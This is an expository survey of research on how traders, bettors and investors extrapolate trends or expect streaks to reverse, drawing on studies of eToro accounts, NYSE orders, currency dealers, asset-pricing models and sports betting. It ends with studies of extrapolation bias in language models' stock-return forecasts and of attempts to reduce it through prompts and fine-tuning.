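Kogan, Makarov and colleagues (2023), in *Are Cryptos Different?*, found that traders treated gains on cryptocurrencies differently from gains on stocks and gold, which they shouldn't do if feelings about gains and losses were the whole explanation. The study covers 200,000 accounts at eToro, an international online broker, between 2015 and 2019. When a stock or gold rose, these traders sold enough of it to reduce its share of their portfolios, but they let a cryptocurrency's share grow when its price rose.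 People who traded both stocks and cryptocurrencies showed the same contrast.

Price changes alter an asset's share of a portfolio even when nobody trades. Suppose a trader holds $500 of an asset in a $1,000 portfolio and the asset gains 20%. Its share rises from 50% to 54.5%, and selling $50 of it would bring the share back to 50%. In the standard model that Kogan and colleagues use, a trader whose expectations and view of the risks have not changed would make that sale, so letting the share grow implies greater optimism.

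The traders followed the trend in cryptocurrencies mostly by doing nothing, which could also mean that they weren't paying attention. Kogan and colleagues therefore looked separately at people who had traded something in the past week, and at active traders with at least 30% of their money in each kind of asset, and found the same contrast in both groups. High fees do not seem to explain the contrast either. Gold was also expensive to trade, and when eToro removed its fees for stocks in 18 countries, traders there did not rebalance their stocks more often. Cryptocurrencies' lack of earnings news can't be the whole reason, because gold has no earnings news either and traders still bet against its trends.

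Kogan and colleagues suspect that traders see a rising cryptocurrency price as a sign that more people will adopt the currency, which would push the price up further. Jin and Peng suggest that the law of small numbers may also contribute, because investors are less sure what drives cryptocurrency prices and so infer more from a trend. Neither study measured what the traders believed. The traders' behavior hardly changed after cryptocurrency prices crashed in early 2018, which suggests that the crash did little to change whatever they believed.

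This is strong evidence that the disposition effect depends on how people think about an asset. It doesn't test the effect directly, though, because Kogan and colleagues related trades mainly to the same day's return rather than to the gain or loss since purchase. The accounts were also small, averaging just under $1,000, and eToro supplied data only on users who had at some point chosen to copy another trader. These users' taste in stocks was still fairly typical. Rankings of stocks by number of owners at eToro and at Robinhood, a popular American broker, had a correlation of 0.68.

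### Individuals who buy what institutions sell

Trading against recent returns is not necessarily a mistake. In *Individual Investor Trading and Stock Returns*, Kaniel, Saar and Titman (2008) studied $1.55 trillion of orders that individuals executed in 2,034 stocks on the New York Stock Exchange between 2000 and 2003. For each stock, they picked out weeks in which individuals bought or sold more heavily, on balance, than in any of the previous nine weeks. The table shows average returns relative to the market.

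| | Previous 20 trading days | The week itself | Next 20 trading days |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weeks of heavy buying | −2.47% | −1.11% | +0.80% |
| Weeks of heavy selling | +3.15% | +1.80% | −0.33% |

Individuals bought after falls and sold after rises, and on average prices then moved in their favor. Kaniel and colleagues think these returns compensated individuals for taking the other side of institutions' urgent trades. An institution that needs to sell quickly has to accept a low price to attract buyers, and the price recovers once the selling stops. The returns were larger in stocks that are harder to trade, as this explanation implies.

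A person who buys a fallen stock because it is "due" to rise provides the same service as a professional who knows that an institution is in a hurry to sell. But once Kaniel and colleagues took individuals' net buying into account, they found no separate tendency for stocks that had fallen in the past week to recover, so someone who simply bought whatever had fallen could not count on the same profit.

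In the New York data, prices fell after individuals sold, which is hard to reconcile with Jin and Peng's model. In the model, believers sell after a recent rise and miss out on gains because the price tends to keep rising. The model leaves out institutions that need to trade quickly, and their effect on prices may outweigh momentum over a few weeks. The result may also depend on what moved the price. Jin and Peng cite work by Luo and colleagues in which individuals trade against large earnings surprises and thereby contribute to momentum.

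The New York records combine all individuals' trades in a stock, so they cannot show whether any one seller had a gain. They also leave out many orders that brokers filled elsewhere. Charles Schwab, for example, handled two thirds of its customers' orders internally in late 2003. Kaniel and colleagues argue that the orders that reached the exchange were mostly those that brokers could not match among their own customers. If so, the data would still show whether individuals were buying or selling more.

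### Streaks that last seconds

Currency dealers are professionals who lose money if they misjudge the next price. Bleaney, Bougheas and Li (2014), in *Do Psychological Fallacies Influence Trading in Financial Markets?*, examined about 257,000 trades of dollars for German marks between banks from May to August 1996. This is the closest that any of these studies comes to the sequences in laboratory experiments. For every trade, they counted how many times in a row the price had just moved in the same direction, and noted whether the dealer who started the trade bet with the streak or against it. Their estimates imply these shares:

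| Length of the streak in price moves | Dealers who traded with it |
|---|---|
| 1 | 60% |
| 2 | 36% |
| 3 | 29% |
| 4 | 24% |
| 5 | 21% |
| 6 or more | 18% |

The longer the streak, the more often dealers bet that it would end, as the gambler's fallacy implies. They showed no sign of switching to bets on continuation after long streaks, although both the regime-switching model and the law of small numbers predict that switch for people who are unsure about the source. The speed of the price movement mattered much less than its length.

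Dealers may have had good reason to expect reversals, because the next price move after a streak tended to go the other way. But Bleaney and colleagues warn that the dealers' own trades could have caused this, since buying dollars pushes the dollar up. Streaks predicted almost nothing about the five trades after that. When Bleaney and colleagues added a statistical forecast based on the last 15 price changes, it explained part of the dealers' behavior but only slightly reduced the effect of streaks. They conclude that the dealers were partly exploiting real patterns and partly committing the gambler's fallacy.

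The second half of that conclusion is less secure. Half of the trades came within nine seconds of the previous one, and dealers trading that fast are often getting rid of currency they have just taken on from someone else. Bleaney and colleagues allowed for this by including the direction of the previous trade, but they could not see who was trading, how much, or what each dealer already held. A dealer who sells dollars after five small rises may expect a fall or may have too many dollars. The researchers also had to estimate the underlying price by assuming a fixed gap between buying and selling prices. If the true gap varied, the error would affect both the measured price move and its apparent relation to the trade.

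## Evidence from prices

Investors who misjudge streaks move prices only if many of them make the same mistake at the same time, and if investors who know better don't trade enough to offset it.

### When shared mistakes reach prices

An investor who follows trends and one who bets against them can cancel each other out, as Loh and Warachka (2006), in *Unifying Behavioral Biases Under a Market Probability Measure*, point out. Experiments and surveys have found both types, often in the same group. Loh and Warachka summarize what is left after such offsetting as a single number p, the probability that the market as a whole gives to a rise. If a stock typically moves σ above or below its average return, and the true chance of each is one half, the market misjudges the stock's expected return by

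2σ(p − ½).

For a stock that typically moves 10% in a month, a p of 52% means an error of 0.4 percentage points a month. If every investor had the average belief that Bloomfield and Hales found after graphs with few reversals, p would be 61% and the error would be 2.2 points a month. None of the stock studies described below found a monthly effect that large. If investors hold such beliefs, most of the error must be absent from prices.

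Rational traders could remove any remaining effect on prices. Loh and Warachka note that, in theory, a few patient, well-funded investors are enough to do this, even if everyone else is biased. In 1990 De Long and colleagues gave one reason why such investors may hold back. The mood of other traders is partly unpredictable, so a price that is too high today may be even higher next month, and anyone who bet against it would lose money in the meantime. Economists call this noise-trader risk.

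*The Limits of Arbitrage* (Shleifer and Vishny, 1997) shows how the risk arises even in a trade that is certain to pay off eventually. In its example, futures contracts on the same German bond cost 240,000 marks in London and 245,000 in Frankfurt. An arbitrageur buys in London, sells in Frankfurt and deposits 6,500 marks. If both prices move to 242,500, the arbitrageur gains 5,000 marks. But if the Frankfurt price first rises to 250,000, the arbitrageur must immediately pay the exchange 5,000 marks, and anyone who can't raise the money has to close the position at a loss.

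Most arbitrageurs also invest other people's money. Their clients often don't understand the strategy and see only that it has lost money, so they may withdraw funds just when the opportunity is best. In Shleifer and Vishny's model, pessimistic traders hold an asset's price below its true value, and arbitrageurs raise the price by the amount they invest. For example, if the asset is worth $100, pessimism takes off $30 and arbitrageurs invest all of their $20, the price is $90. Now suppose that pessimism deepens to $40 before the price finally returns to $100. The new price depends on how clients react to the loss:

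| Clients' reaction | Money left to invest | Price |
|---|---|---|
| They replace what the arbitrageurs lost | $20 | $80 |
| They neither add nor withdraw money | $17 | $77 |
| They withdraw $1 for every $1 lost | $12 | $72 |
| They withdraw $2 for every $1 lost | $0 | $60 |

In the third case, the arbitrageurs know that an asset selling for $72 will soon be worth $100, but they have little more than half their original money to buy it. If they fear this outcome, they will also invest less at the start. The clients may be rational to withdraw their money, because they can't tell bad luck from lack of skill. Clients who read too much into short records, like those in Rabin's examples, would presumably withdraw even more.

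The argument applies best to mistakes that affect many stocks at once. A fund that bets against separate errors in hundreds of companies can expect some of its gains and losses to cancel out, so clients will see a steadier record. If investors become more enthusiastic about all fast-growing companies at the same time, the fund's losses will not cancel out in this way.

### Extrapolators and rational traders in one market

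*X-CAPM*, a 2014 draft by Barberis, Greenwood and colleagues published in the *Journal of Financial Economics* in 2015, models the stock market as a whole with two kinds of investors. Extrapolators forecast price changes from past price changes, while rational traders understand both the market and the extrapolators. The rational traders have unlimited time and no clients, but they still leave much of the mispricing in place.

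The model defines sentiment, S, as a weighted average of past annual price changes, in which the weights fade at a rate β. Extrapolators expect the price to change by S over the next year. The market price is then

P = A + BS + D/r,

where D is the current dividend, r is the interest rate, and A and B are constants that depend on the mix of investors. In a market with only rational traders the middle term would disappear. Barberis, Greenwood and colleagues estimated β from the Gallup survey that Greenwood and Shleifer had studied, and got about 0.5. At that value, extrapolators give a price change from three years earlier 22% as much weight as the latest one.

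When dividends rise, the price goes up because the stock is worth more. Extrapolators see the increase and become more optimistic, and their buying raises the price again. This feedback loop multiplies the effect of the news by 1/(1 − βB). When three quarters of investors are extrapolators, B is 0.99 with the draft's other values, and the multiplier is 1.98. Dividend news worth $10 a share therefore raises the price by $19.80. The table, calculated from the model's equations, shows what happens to the excess on average. The last two columns are relative to an ordinary year.

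| Time since the news | Excess in the price | Change extrapolators expect over the next year | Actual average change over the next year |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | $9.80 | +$9.90 | −$6.20 |
| 1 year | $3.60 | +$3.70 | −$2.30 |
| 2 years | $1.40 | +$1.40 | −$0.90 |

Rational traders know that the price is too high, but they sell only moderately because they expect extrapolators to stay optimistic for a while and keep supporting the price. The overpricing fades as the original price rise becomes older and influences extrapolators' forecasts less.

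In this model, when extrapolators and rational traders are equal in number, annual price changes are 30% more volatile than in a fully rational market. That figure may be too high, because extrapolators in the model trade fully on their forecasts, whereas Vanguard's clients acted on theirs only weakly. Nobody knows the real proportion of extrapolators, and the surveys can't reveal it, because the average forecast in the model follows past returns even if only a small minority extrapolates.

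Extrapolators can keep affecting prices for a long time even if they lose money. In simulations that start with wealth divided equally between extrapolators and the other group, extrapolators still hold 40% of it after 50 years, on average. They can also use their wages to keep trading at a loss for a long time, and new, inexperienced investors replace those who give up.

The model explains high volatility and low returns after high prices, but not momentum. Its price changes tend to reverse over every horizon, whereas actual returns tend to continue for some months. Extrapolation alone therefore seems insufficient to explain both momentum and the low returns that follow high prices. Theories that produce both add a belief that trends will reverse, such as the expected earnings reversals in the regime-switching model or the gambler's fallacy in Jin and Peng's.

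### Drift, momentum and long-run reversal

Stock prices keep moving in the direction of an earnings surprise for weeks after the announcement. In a typical study of this drift, researchers subtract a company's earnings in the same quarter of the previous year from its latest quarterly earnings, divide the difference by its usual variation, and rank companies by the result. Bernard's 1992 survey, which Barberis and colleagues cite in their 1998 paper on the regime-switching model, reports that the stocks with the best surprises beat those with the worst by a risk-adjusted 4.2% over the next 60 trading days. Other researchers found similar drift after share repurchases, stock splits, and companies' decisions to start or stop paying dividends.

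Jegadeesh and Titman reported in 1993 that returns on American stocks tend to continue over six months, and Rouwenhorst later found this momentum in other countries. The tendency is weaker in whole markets. Cutler and colleagues found that between 1960 and 1988, the correlation between a stock index's return in one month and its return in the next averaged about 0.1 across countries. If an index returned 5 percentage points more than usual one month, one would therefore expect it to return about half a point more than usual the next.

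Over longer periods the pattern reverses. De Bondt and Thaler found in 1985, using American data going back to 1933, that stocks with extremely poor returns over five years went on to do much better than those with extremely high returns. Zarowin found that stocks of companies with a series of bad earnings later outperformed those of companies with a series of good earnings. Many later studies ranked stocks by price relative to measures such as cash flow, instead of by past returns. Lakonishok and colleagues found that the cheapest tenth of stocks by such measures returned 8 to 10 percentage points a year more than the most expensive tenth.

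These results come from data that end in the 1990s or earlier, and traders have had reason to exploit them since. *Streaks in earnings surprises and the cross-section of stock returns* (Loh and Warachka, 2011) reports a drift of 0.65% a month from 1984 to 2009 for stocks held for six months. Bernard's figure works out at about 1.5% a month. The two are not directly comparable, because Loh and Warachka measured surprises against analysts' forecasts, compared fifths of the market, and held the stocks for longer, when most of the drift may have been over. But the older figure is probably a poor guide to what a trader could earn now.

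### Chance, risk and other kinds of bias

Besides attributing the anomalies to chance, Fama argued in 1998 that many long-term anomalies shrink or disappear when researchers measure normal returns in another reasonable way. Errors in measuring normal returns add up over time. If a researcher's estimate of a stock's normal return is 0.2 percentage points a month too low, the stock will appear to beat expectations by 12 points over five years, but by only 0.6 points over three months. Long-run reversal is therefore much more vulnerable to this objection than the drift after earnings announcements. Chance is a weak explanation for momentum, because researchers found it again in markets they had not used to discover it.

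Fama and French proposed that cheap stocks earn more because they are riskier. Their three-factor model relates a stock's return to the market's return, the returns of small companies relative to large ones, and the returns of cheap stocks relative to expensive ones. According to Barberis and colleagues, Fama and French think the model can explain long-run reversal but not momentum. Even for reversal, the model shows only that past losers move together with other cheap stocks, and investors could be undervaluing all of them.

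La Porta tried to distinguish the two explanations using analysts' forecasts. Companies that analysts expected to grow fastest over the long term had much lower returns afterwards than those they expected to grow slowest. The favored companies' share prices also tended to fall when the companies next announced earnings, while the others' prices rose. La Porta and colleagues found the same pattern when they identified expensive and cheap stocks from company accounts. Risk can explain why a stock earns little, but it is a poor explanation for losses on the days when investors learn about profits, which disappointment explains easily.

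The kind of mistake investors made cannot be inferred from their disappointment. In the same year as the regime-switching model, Daniel, Hirshleifer and Subrahmanyam attributed both underreaction and overreaction to overconfidence. In their theory, investors trust their own judgment too much, and that trust grows when events prove them right but hardly falls when events prove them wrong.

Loh and Warachka compared the two explanations in 2006, using analysts' forecasts for 2,087 companies between 1986 and 2004. They built measures of each bias and estimated from past returns how strongly each was related to prices. A trading strategy based on representativeness and conservatism earned 14.5% a year after adjustments for company size, value and momentum, while one based on overconfidence earned no statistically significant profit. This seems to favor the psychology behind the regime-switching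 model. However, they estimated the relationship separately for 66 industries and for different four-year periods. A strategy fitted that flexibly could make money even if investors erred in a different direction than the theory predicts.

### Sorting companies by the sequence of their results

Theorists designed or adapted both the regime-switching model and the law of small numbers to produce the broad patterns, so those patterns can't distinguish between the two. The order of past results offers a better test. If investors care about streaks, two companies with equally good latest news should have different returns if only one has had a streak.

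Chan, Frankel and Kothari (2004), in *Testing behavioral finance theories using trends and consistency in financial performance*, wanted such a test because psychologists have described so many biases that theorists can nearly always find one to fit a known price pattern. They examined how returns depended on the trend and consistency of companies' accounting results. They found some support for conservatism, but none for theories based on representativeness, which imply that investors overpay for companies with a consistent record of growth. These results support the regime-switching model's explanation of underreaction more than its explanation of overreaction.

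The question remains open for other measures of performance. Ahmed and Safdar (2017) report evidence that investors rely on representativeness when they interpret consistent sales growth.

Loh and Warachka designed their later study to test the two theories against each other. For each company, they compared quarterly earnings with analysts' average forecast and recorded whether the surprise was good or bad. They counted two or more consecutive surprises of the same kind as a streak, and compared companies whose latest surprise extended a streak with those whose latest surprise ended one.

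Investors who expect streaks to end will be too skeptical of a company with several good surprises, so its price should keep rising after the latest one. They partly expect the surprise that ends a streak, so the price should need little further adjustment after it. The regime-switching model implies the reverse, because its investors are most likely to expect a trend after a streak. They should underreact less to another good surprise than to one that breaks a run of bad ones.

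Loh and Warachka sorted stocks into five groups by the size of the latest surprise and held them for six months. The table shows average monthly returns in percent, adjusted for the market, company size, value and momentum.

| Latest surprise | Worst fifth of surprises | Best fifth of surprises | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ended a streak | +0.06 | +0.10 | 0.04 |
| Extended a streak to 2 or 3 | −0.33 | +0.45 | 0.78 |
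| Extended a streak to 4 or 5 | −0.54 | +0.38 | 0.92 |
| Extended a streak to 6 to 9 | −0.76 | +0.43 | 1.19 |
| Extended a streak to 10 or more | −0.67 | +0.45 | 1.12 |

Stock prices drifted after earnings surprises that extended a streak, but hardly at all after surprises that ended one. Loh and Warachka conclude that investors commit the gambler's fallacy. The published version of their paper, *Streaks in Earnings Surprises and the Cross-Section of Stock Returns*, attributes about half of all drift after earnings announcements to streaks. They got similar results when they defined a trend as the latest surprise matching the majority over the past three years.

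The long streaks are a problem for both theories. Ten quarterly surprises take two and a half years, and by then both the regime-switching investor and a believer in the law of small numbers who is unsure about the company should be overreacting. Prices still moved too little. Loh and Warachka found one hint of the predicted shift to overreaction. Among companies with unusually variable earnings or wide disagreement between analysts, the effect of a streak of ten or more fell to 0.69% a month and was no longer statistically significant. In Rabin's theory, such uncertainty should weaken the gambler's fallacy, but even for these companies the estimate did not become negative.

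The growth in the effect comes entirely from bad news. Returns after good surprises were about the same for streaks of any length, while returns after bad surprises got worse as streaks lengthened, until the streaks were very long. Limits to arbitrage may be part of the reason. Any investor can buy a stock that is too cheap, but profiting from one that is too expensive means borrowing shares and selling them, which costs more and can lead to large losses.

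These results could also arise without investors expecting reversals. Loh and Warachka's data contain about 60% as many streaks of three as of two, compared with the 50% expected from fair coin tosses. Surprises therefore tended to repeat, and an investor who treated each one as independent would underestimate the chance that a streak would continue. Bernard and Thomas had given a similar explanation for the drift. To address this possibility, Loh and Warachka separated companies whose surprises were statistically related from those whose surprises seemed independent, and found that streaks mattered in both groups.

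That reply helps but isn't decisive, because a company's record contains at most a hundred or so quarterly surprises, and usually far fewer. Tests on short records often fail to detect real streakiness, as Ritzwoller and Romano showed for basketball, so surprises that seemed independent were probably streaky at some companies.

Loh and Warachka studied streaks of earnings surprises, whereas the investor in the regime-switching model watches rises and falls in earnings. A company's earnings can rise every year and still fall short of analysts' forecasts every time. Their result is therefore strong evidence against the idea that investors overreact to streaks of surprises, but weaker evidence against overreaction to long periods of growth. The main support for that kind of overreaction is still the reversals found by De Bondt and Thaler and by Zarowin.

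### When recent returns dominate forecasts

The tests on companies use streaks of news. Cassella and Gulen (2018), in *Extrapolation bias and the predictability of stock returns by price-scaled variables*, tested whether extrapolation of returns affects the whole market. They used surveys to estimate how much weight investors gave to recent returns relative to older ones, and found that this weight varied considerably over time. High prices relative to measures such as dividends were followed by low returns over the next year only when investors gave heavy weight to recent returns.

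This fits the survey-based price model well. When β is high, extrapolators soon forget an old price rise, so the mispricing it caused corrects quickly enough to affect the next year's returns. The mispricing lasts much longer when β is low. A theory in which high prices simply reflect low risk would need another explanation for why the link between prices and later returns depends on people's survey answers.

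The result is less informative about the two theories of streaks. The investor in the regime-switching model always expects the same return, so the model cannot account for a changing habit of extrapolating returns. Barberis, Greenwood and colleagues suggest the law of small numbers as a possible source of extrapolation, but that theory would also have to explain why the weights change.

Earnings may still play a part. In *Earnings Extrapolation And Predictable Stock Market Returns*, a working paper last revised in 2026, Guo (2019) finds that the American market's return in the first month of a quarter helps predict its later returns. The correlation is negative with returns in later months that also begin a quarter and positive with returns in other later months. The two effects nearly cancel, so pooling all months shows almost no connection between past and future returns. Guo finds the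 same pattern across industries and countries. It matches a model in which investors use announced earnings to predict later ones and overlook a regular feature of the reporting calendar.

Guo's evidence conflicts with Greenwood and Shleifer's surveys, in which forecasts followed past returns rather than earnings. People may rely on earnings when they value companies and on returns when someone asks them about the market. But Guo's evidence comes only from prices, so it can't show what investors were thinking.

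### Betting on teams with winning streaks

A stock has no final date when its true value is revealed, so any claim that it is mispriced depends on a theory of normal returns. A bet on a game, by contrast, pays off within days, and the result does not depend on what bettors believed. Risk is also a poor explanation for predictable losses on these bets, because the outcome of one game has almost nothing to do with the state of the economy.

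In American basketball and football, most bets are on the point spread, the bookmaker's estimate of the winning margin. A bet on a team favored by 6 points wins only if the team covers the spread, meaning it wins the game by more than 6. A bettor typically risks $11 to win $10 and must win 52.4% of the time to break even. If bettors believe too strongly in winning streaks, spreads will be too high for teams on a winning streak, and those teams will cover less than half the time.

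The first well-known test was Camerer's *Does the Basketball Market Believe in the 'Hot Hand'?* (1989). According to Byrnes and Farinella's review in the *Sport Journal*, Camerer studied professional games between 1983 and 1986 and found that streaks affected the spread but not the results. They infer that betting against teams on winning streaks would have been profitable, but other accounts of the study say that the bookmaker's commission would have absorbed any gain. A real bias can persist if it is too small for bettors to profit from correcting it. For example, if teams on winning streaks covered the spread 48% of the time, people betting against them would win 52% of their bets but still lose money after commission.

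Evidence from football is less consistent. Byrnes and Farinella report that Gandar and colleagues found no significant bias in professional games from 1980 to 1985. *The Gambler's Fallacy* (2011) tested imaginary bets on college teams that had lost their last two games both on the field and against the spread. From 2006 to 2010, these bets won more often than chance was likely to explain, but not often enough to make a profit. Bets on teams in the major conferences were profitable, though a result from a subset of teams is easier to find by chance. Despite the paper's title, these results suggest that the market expected losing teams to keep losing, which is closer to the hot-hand belief than to the gambler's fallacy.

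Durham, Hertzel and Martin (2005), in *The Market Impact of Trends and Sequences in Performance*, used the football betting market to test the regime-switching model. They found "scant evidence" that bettors behaved as the model predicts. The model implies that confidence in a streak grows steadily with its length, but *Individual reaction to past performance sequences* reports that the market's response in the betting data changed direction as streaks became longer. Loh and Warachka count this as support for Rabin's theory, which allows for such a change.

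However, prices in these markets are not a simple average of bettors' opinions. Researchers used to assume that bookmakers set each spread to attract equal money on both sides. *Bettor Belief in the "Hot Hand"* (Paul, Weinbach and Humphreys, 2014) found that people bet significantly more on professional football teams that had repeatedly beaten the spread, even though earlier research on spreads had found no hot-hand effect in that league. Bettors evidently believed in streaks, but prices alone would not have revealed this because bookmakers did not fully adjust the spread to match.

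*Individual reaction to past performance sequences* follows 500 customers of an online bookmaker from 2005 to 2010, who placed an average of 204 bets each. Customers put 16% of their money on teams with long winning streaks, which made up only 8% of comparable bets available at similar prices. They put 3% on teams with long losing streaks, which made up 7% of those bets. Most customers (78%) favored winning teams in this way, while 5% favored losing ones.

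The study also sorted customers by how they responded to the length of a streak. For 55%, the preference for a team rose steadily from long losing streaks to long winning ones, as the regime-switching model predicts. Only 8% showed the change of direction that Rabin's theory predicts. This is the best evidence for the regime-switching model outside the laboratory, and it is the opposite of what Durham and colleagues found in prices. But a steady preference for winners could have other explanations. Some customers may enjoy backing a successful team, and bettors who know little about the odds might favor recent winners without thinking about regimes.

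Customers earned about the same return whether they bet on teams with winning streaks or against them. They therefore had no special knowledge, and the bookmaker's prices were about right despite a bias most customers shared. The bookmaker could ignore that bias by accepting more money on one side and collecting a commission from both. On a stock exchange, nobody has to offer the correct price. If most investors favored companies with long records of success, other traders would have to sell to those investors and take the risks that make arbitrageurs cautious.

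## Tests of language models as forecasters of returns

Researchers have begun to test large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, on forecasting tasks first designed for people. A language model produces text by repeatedly predicting the next word or part of a word. It learns to do this from an enormous amount of human writing, including market commentary that treats recent gains as a reason to expect more. Its forecasts may therefore repeat the writers' errors. Companies replace these models often, so a result for one version may not hold for the next.

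### GPT-4o in the stock-ranking contests

Chen and colleagues tested GPT-4o, which OpenAI released in 2024, on 1,283 of the weekly Forcerank contests in which people had ranked ten stocks. For each contest, they gave the model the ten stocks' returns over the past 12 weeks, without names or dates, and asked it to rank the stocks by their return in the following week. In a second version, they gave it price charts instead of numbers. The table shows the effect of a past return 10 percentage points higher.

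| When the return occurred | People's ranking | GPT-4o's ranking, from numbers | GPT-4o's ranking, from charts | Actual return in the following week |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Latest week | +1.3 places | +3.9 places | +0.6 places | +0.1 points |
| One week earlier | +0.2 | +0.3 | +0.5 | −0.3 |
| Two weeks earlier | +0.2 | +0.2 | +0.4 | −0.4 |
| Three weeks earlier | +0.3 | +0.1 | +0.3 | −0.3 |

When given returns as numbers, GPT-4o reacted about three times as strongly as people to the latest week and hardly at all to earlier ones. The latest week's return did not predict the next week's (the +0.1 is not distinguishable from zero), while returns from the three weeks before tended to reverse slightly. There is weak evidence that the stocks GPT-4o favored went on to earn lower returns than the others. The relationship between its rankings and later returns was never significant at the 5% level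 when the model had 12 weeks of data. With 24 weeks, it was significant only after Chen and colleagues controlled for company characteristics.

GPT-4o ranked stocks in nearly the same order as their returns the week before. When Chen and colleagues replaced returns with each stock's rank within its contest, past ranks explained 84% of the variation in the model's answers, compared with 10% for people. This helps explain the correlation of 0.28 between the model's rankings and people's. Once the equation included past ranks, people's rankings no longer helped predict GPT-4o's, so the two seem to have had little in common besides a preference for the previous week's winners.

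The results were almost the same when Chen and colleagues relabeled the numbers as quarterly changes in cash flow. GPT-4o may therefore have been sorting mostly by the last column, as it would with other tables, rather than using anything it had learned about stocks. The weights declined much more gradually with charts, which have no last column to sort by.

### Prompts and simulated series

Chen and colleagues also gave GPT-4o the S&P 500's returns for the previous 12 months and asked whether the market would rise, stay flat or fall over the next six months. They repeated this for 438 months between 1987 and 2024, scoring the answers 1, 0 and −1. The scores tended to be higher when recent returns were higher, although past returns did not significantly predict the market's actual return over the following six months.

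They then tried four changes to the prompt, the instructions that the model receives:

| Change to the prompt | Effect on the score if the latest month's return was 10 points higher |
|---|---|
| None | +0.92 |
| Think step by step | +0.91 |
| Apply an appropriate model | +0.76 |
| Avoid human biases | +0.97 |
| Summary of Greenwood and Shleifer's findings | +0.62 |

The summary warned that investors tend to extrapolate and that their expectations predict returns poorly, and it told the model to consider whether the recent pattern was likely to reverse. It reduced the weight on the latest month by about 30% and the total weight on all 12 months by about a quarter, so most of the extrapolation remained despite the warning.

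On this task, GPT-4o's answers had correlations of 0.67 to 0.74 with those of OpenAI's o1-preview (2024), Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet (2024) and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro (2025).

Chen and colleagues also generated series with a known autocorrelation, from −0.9 to 0.9. At 0.9, a month that is 1 point above average implies that the next six months will total about 4.2 points above average. At −0.9, the same month implies a total about 0.2 points below average. A good forecaster would respond strongly to the latest month in the first case and hardly at all in the second. But a latest return 10 points higher raised GPT-4o's score by 0.66 in the first case and 0.59 in the second.

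Chen and colleagues compare this to the human experiment by Afrouzi and colleagues, in which people overreacted most to the least persistent series. The resemblance is only partial, because people adjusted to persistence, though not enough, while GPT-4o hardly adjusted at all. Responding almost the same way to every series also produces the most overreaction to the least persistent ones, because they call for the smallest response. But each series had only 12 values and the model could give only three answers, so the test could have missed small adjustments.

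### Larger models and longer horizons

Bini, Cong and colleagues (2025, last revised January 2026) got better forecasts from some models in *Behavioral Economics of AI*. They repeated Afrouzi and colleagues' experiment with six models that could read charts. They used 100 series for each of the six levels of persistence, with five rounds of forecasts per series instead of 40.

The smaller models, GPT-4o, Claude 3 Haiku and Gemini 1.5 Flash (all from 2024), made forecasts that implied too much persistence, especially when the true persistence was low, as people's had. The larger models, GPT-4 (from 2023), Claude 3 Opus and Gemini 1.5 Pro (both from 2024), made forecasts of the next value that were close to the best possible, but their forecasts five steps ahead showed the same error as people's. Their forecasts of the next value also showed this error when Bini and colleagues told them that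 the series was autoregressive with a fixed average and persistence. The same kind of information had made no clear difference to people's forecasts.

Size probably doesn't explain the contrast. Bini and colleagues list only unofficial estimates of these models' parameter counts, and none for GPT-4o. GPT-4o also scored higher than GPT-4 on a broad test of knowledge, 88.7 against 86.5. The models may differ mainly because their developers trained them differently.

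The two papers' results agree for GPT-4o, the only model tested in both, but seem to conflict on whether more capable models avoid the error. Real data can't explain the conflict, because GPT-4o also extrapolated from simulated series. Wording might explain it, since Chen and colleagues asked how the model felt about the stock market, while Bini and colleagues used an abstract series. Relabeling the data as cash flows made little difference, but that label was also financial.

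The forecast horizon is a more promising explanation. Chen and colleagues tested other models only on the six-month question, and the larger models in the other study also went wrong when they forecast further ahead. The studies also differed in how many past values the models received, 12 in one and 40 in the other. Testing the same models on the same series, while varying only the horizon and the number of past values, would show which of these matters.

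### Retraining a model

Bini and colleagues also had little success with prompts. Telling 12 models to act as rational investors raised the share of rational answers to questions about beliefs by only 3.3 percentage points, and the evidence for even that effect was weak.

Gao, Jiang and Yan (2026), in *Debiasing LLMs by Fine-tuning*, changed the model itself. They used Qwen3-32B, which the Chinese company Alibaba released in April 2025. Anyone can download and modify its parameters, the numbers that determine its output. They left the original parameters unchanged and trained a small set of additional ones, which typically adds less than 1% to a model's size. Each training example paired past data with the answer a better forecaster would give. The procedure cost a few hundred dollars.

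They first trained the model on about 30,000 examples from autoregressive series, with the mathematically best forecast as the answer. Before training, the model overreacted at every level of persistence. When the values were independent and the model raised its forecast by 10 points, the outcome fell short of the new forecast by an average of 4.6 points. After training, the shortfall was 0.7 points and no longer distinguishable from zero. For a random walk, it dropped from 2.6 points to 0.3. The correction carried over to new series with the same six levels of persistence as the training series, but it may not carry over to other kinds of process.

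Gao and colleagues then had the model forecast monthly returns for companies in the S&P 500 from their previous 12 monthly returns, without names or dates. Nobody knows the best forecast of a real return, so the training examples used the following month's actual return instead. The examples came from 2001 to 2011, and the researchers used data from 2012 to 2015 to help decide when to stop training. In the test period, from 2016 to 2024, if the latest month's return was 10 points higher, the original model raised its forecast by 3.9 points, while the retrained model lowered its forecast by 1.2 points.

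The training therefore removed the extrapolation, but the new forecasts were not necessarily accurate. The weights on all 12 past months became negative, including those on the older months, which should be positive if returns show momentum. If momentum continued among these companies after 2016, the negative weights on the older months were an error in the opposite direction from extrapolation.

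### Optimism and extrapolation

Optimistic forecasts are too high on average, regardless of past returns, while extrapolative forecasts are too high after gains and too low after losses. If a model forecasts 2% every month, its forecasts may be optimistic, but they are not extrapolative. If it forecasts half of last month's return, its forecasts are extrapolative and will be too low after a loss.

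GPT-4o's forecasts had both faults. In another test, Chen and colleagues gave it up to ten years of monthly returns for each of about 500 randomly chosen cases. Its forecasts for the next month averaged 2.0%, while the returns it had received averaged 1.4%. Fewer than 1% of its forecasts were negative.

This optimism depended on how the data were displayed. When the model received the last 12 months as a chart, its forecasts were about 1.8 percentage points higher for a bar chart of returns than for a line chart of prices. Its forecasts from price charts were below the historical average. People in the study by Glaser and colleagues reacted in the opposite way to the two types of chart.

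Guo, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Can Language Models Learn to Forecast Stock Prices?*, tested GPT-5.6, Claude Fable 5 and GLM-5.3, all released in 2026. In each task, a model could look up prices, technical indicators and news available on a given date between May 2025 and June 2026. It then forecast the return of an S&P 500 stock over 1 to 126 trading days. The models predicted gains on 69 to 70% of the 396 tasks, but prices rose on only 51%.

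That gap is not necessarily a mistake, because a forecaster who knows only that every stock has a 53% chance of rising should predict a gain every time. The pattern of errors is more informative. GPT-5.6 got the direction right on 78% of the tasks, which implies that it correctly predicted about 96% of the gains but only about 59% of the falls.

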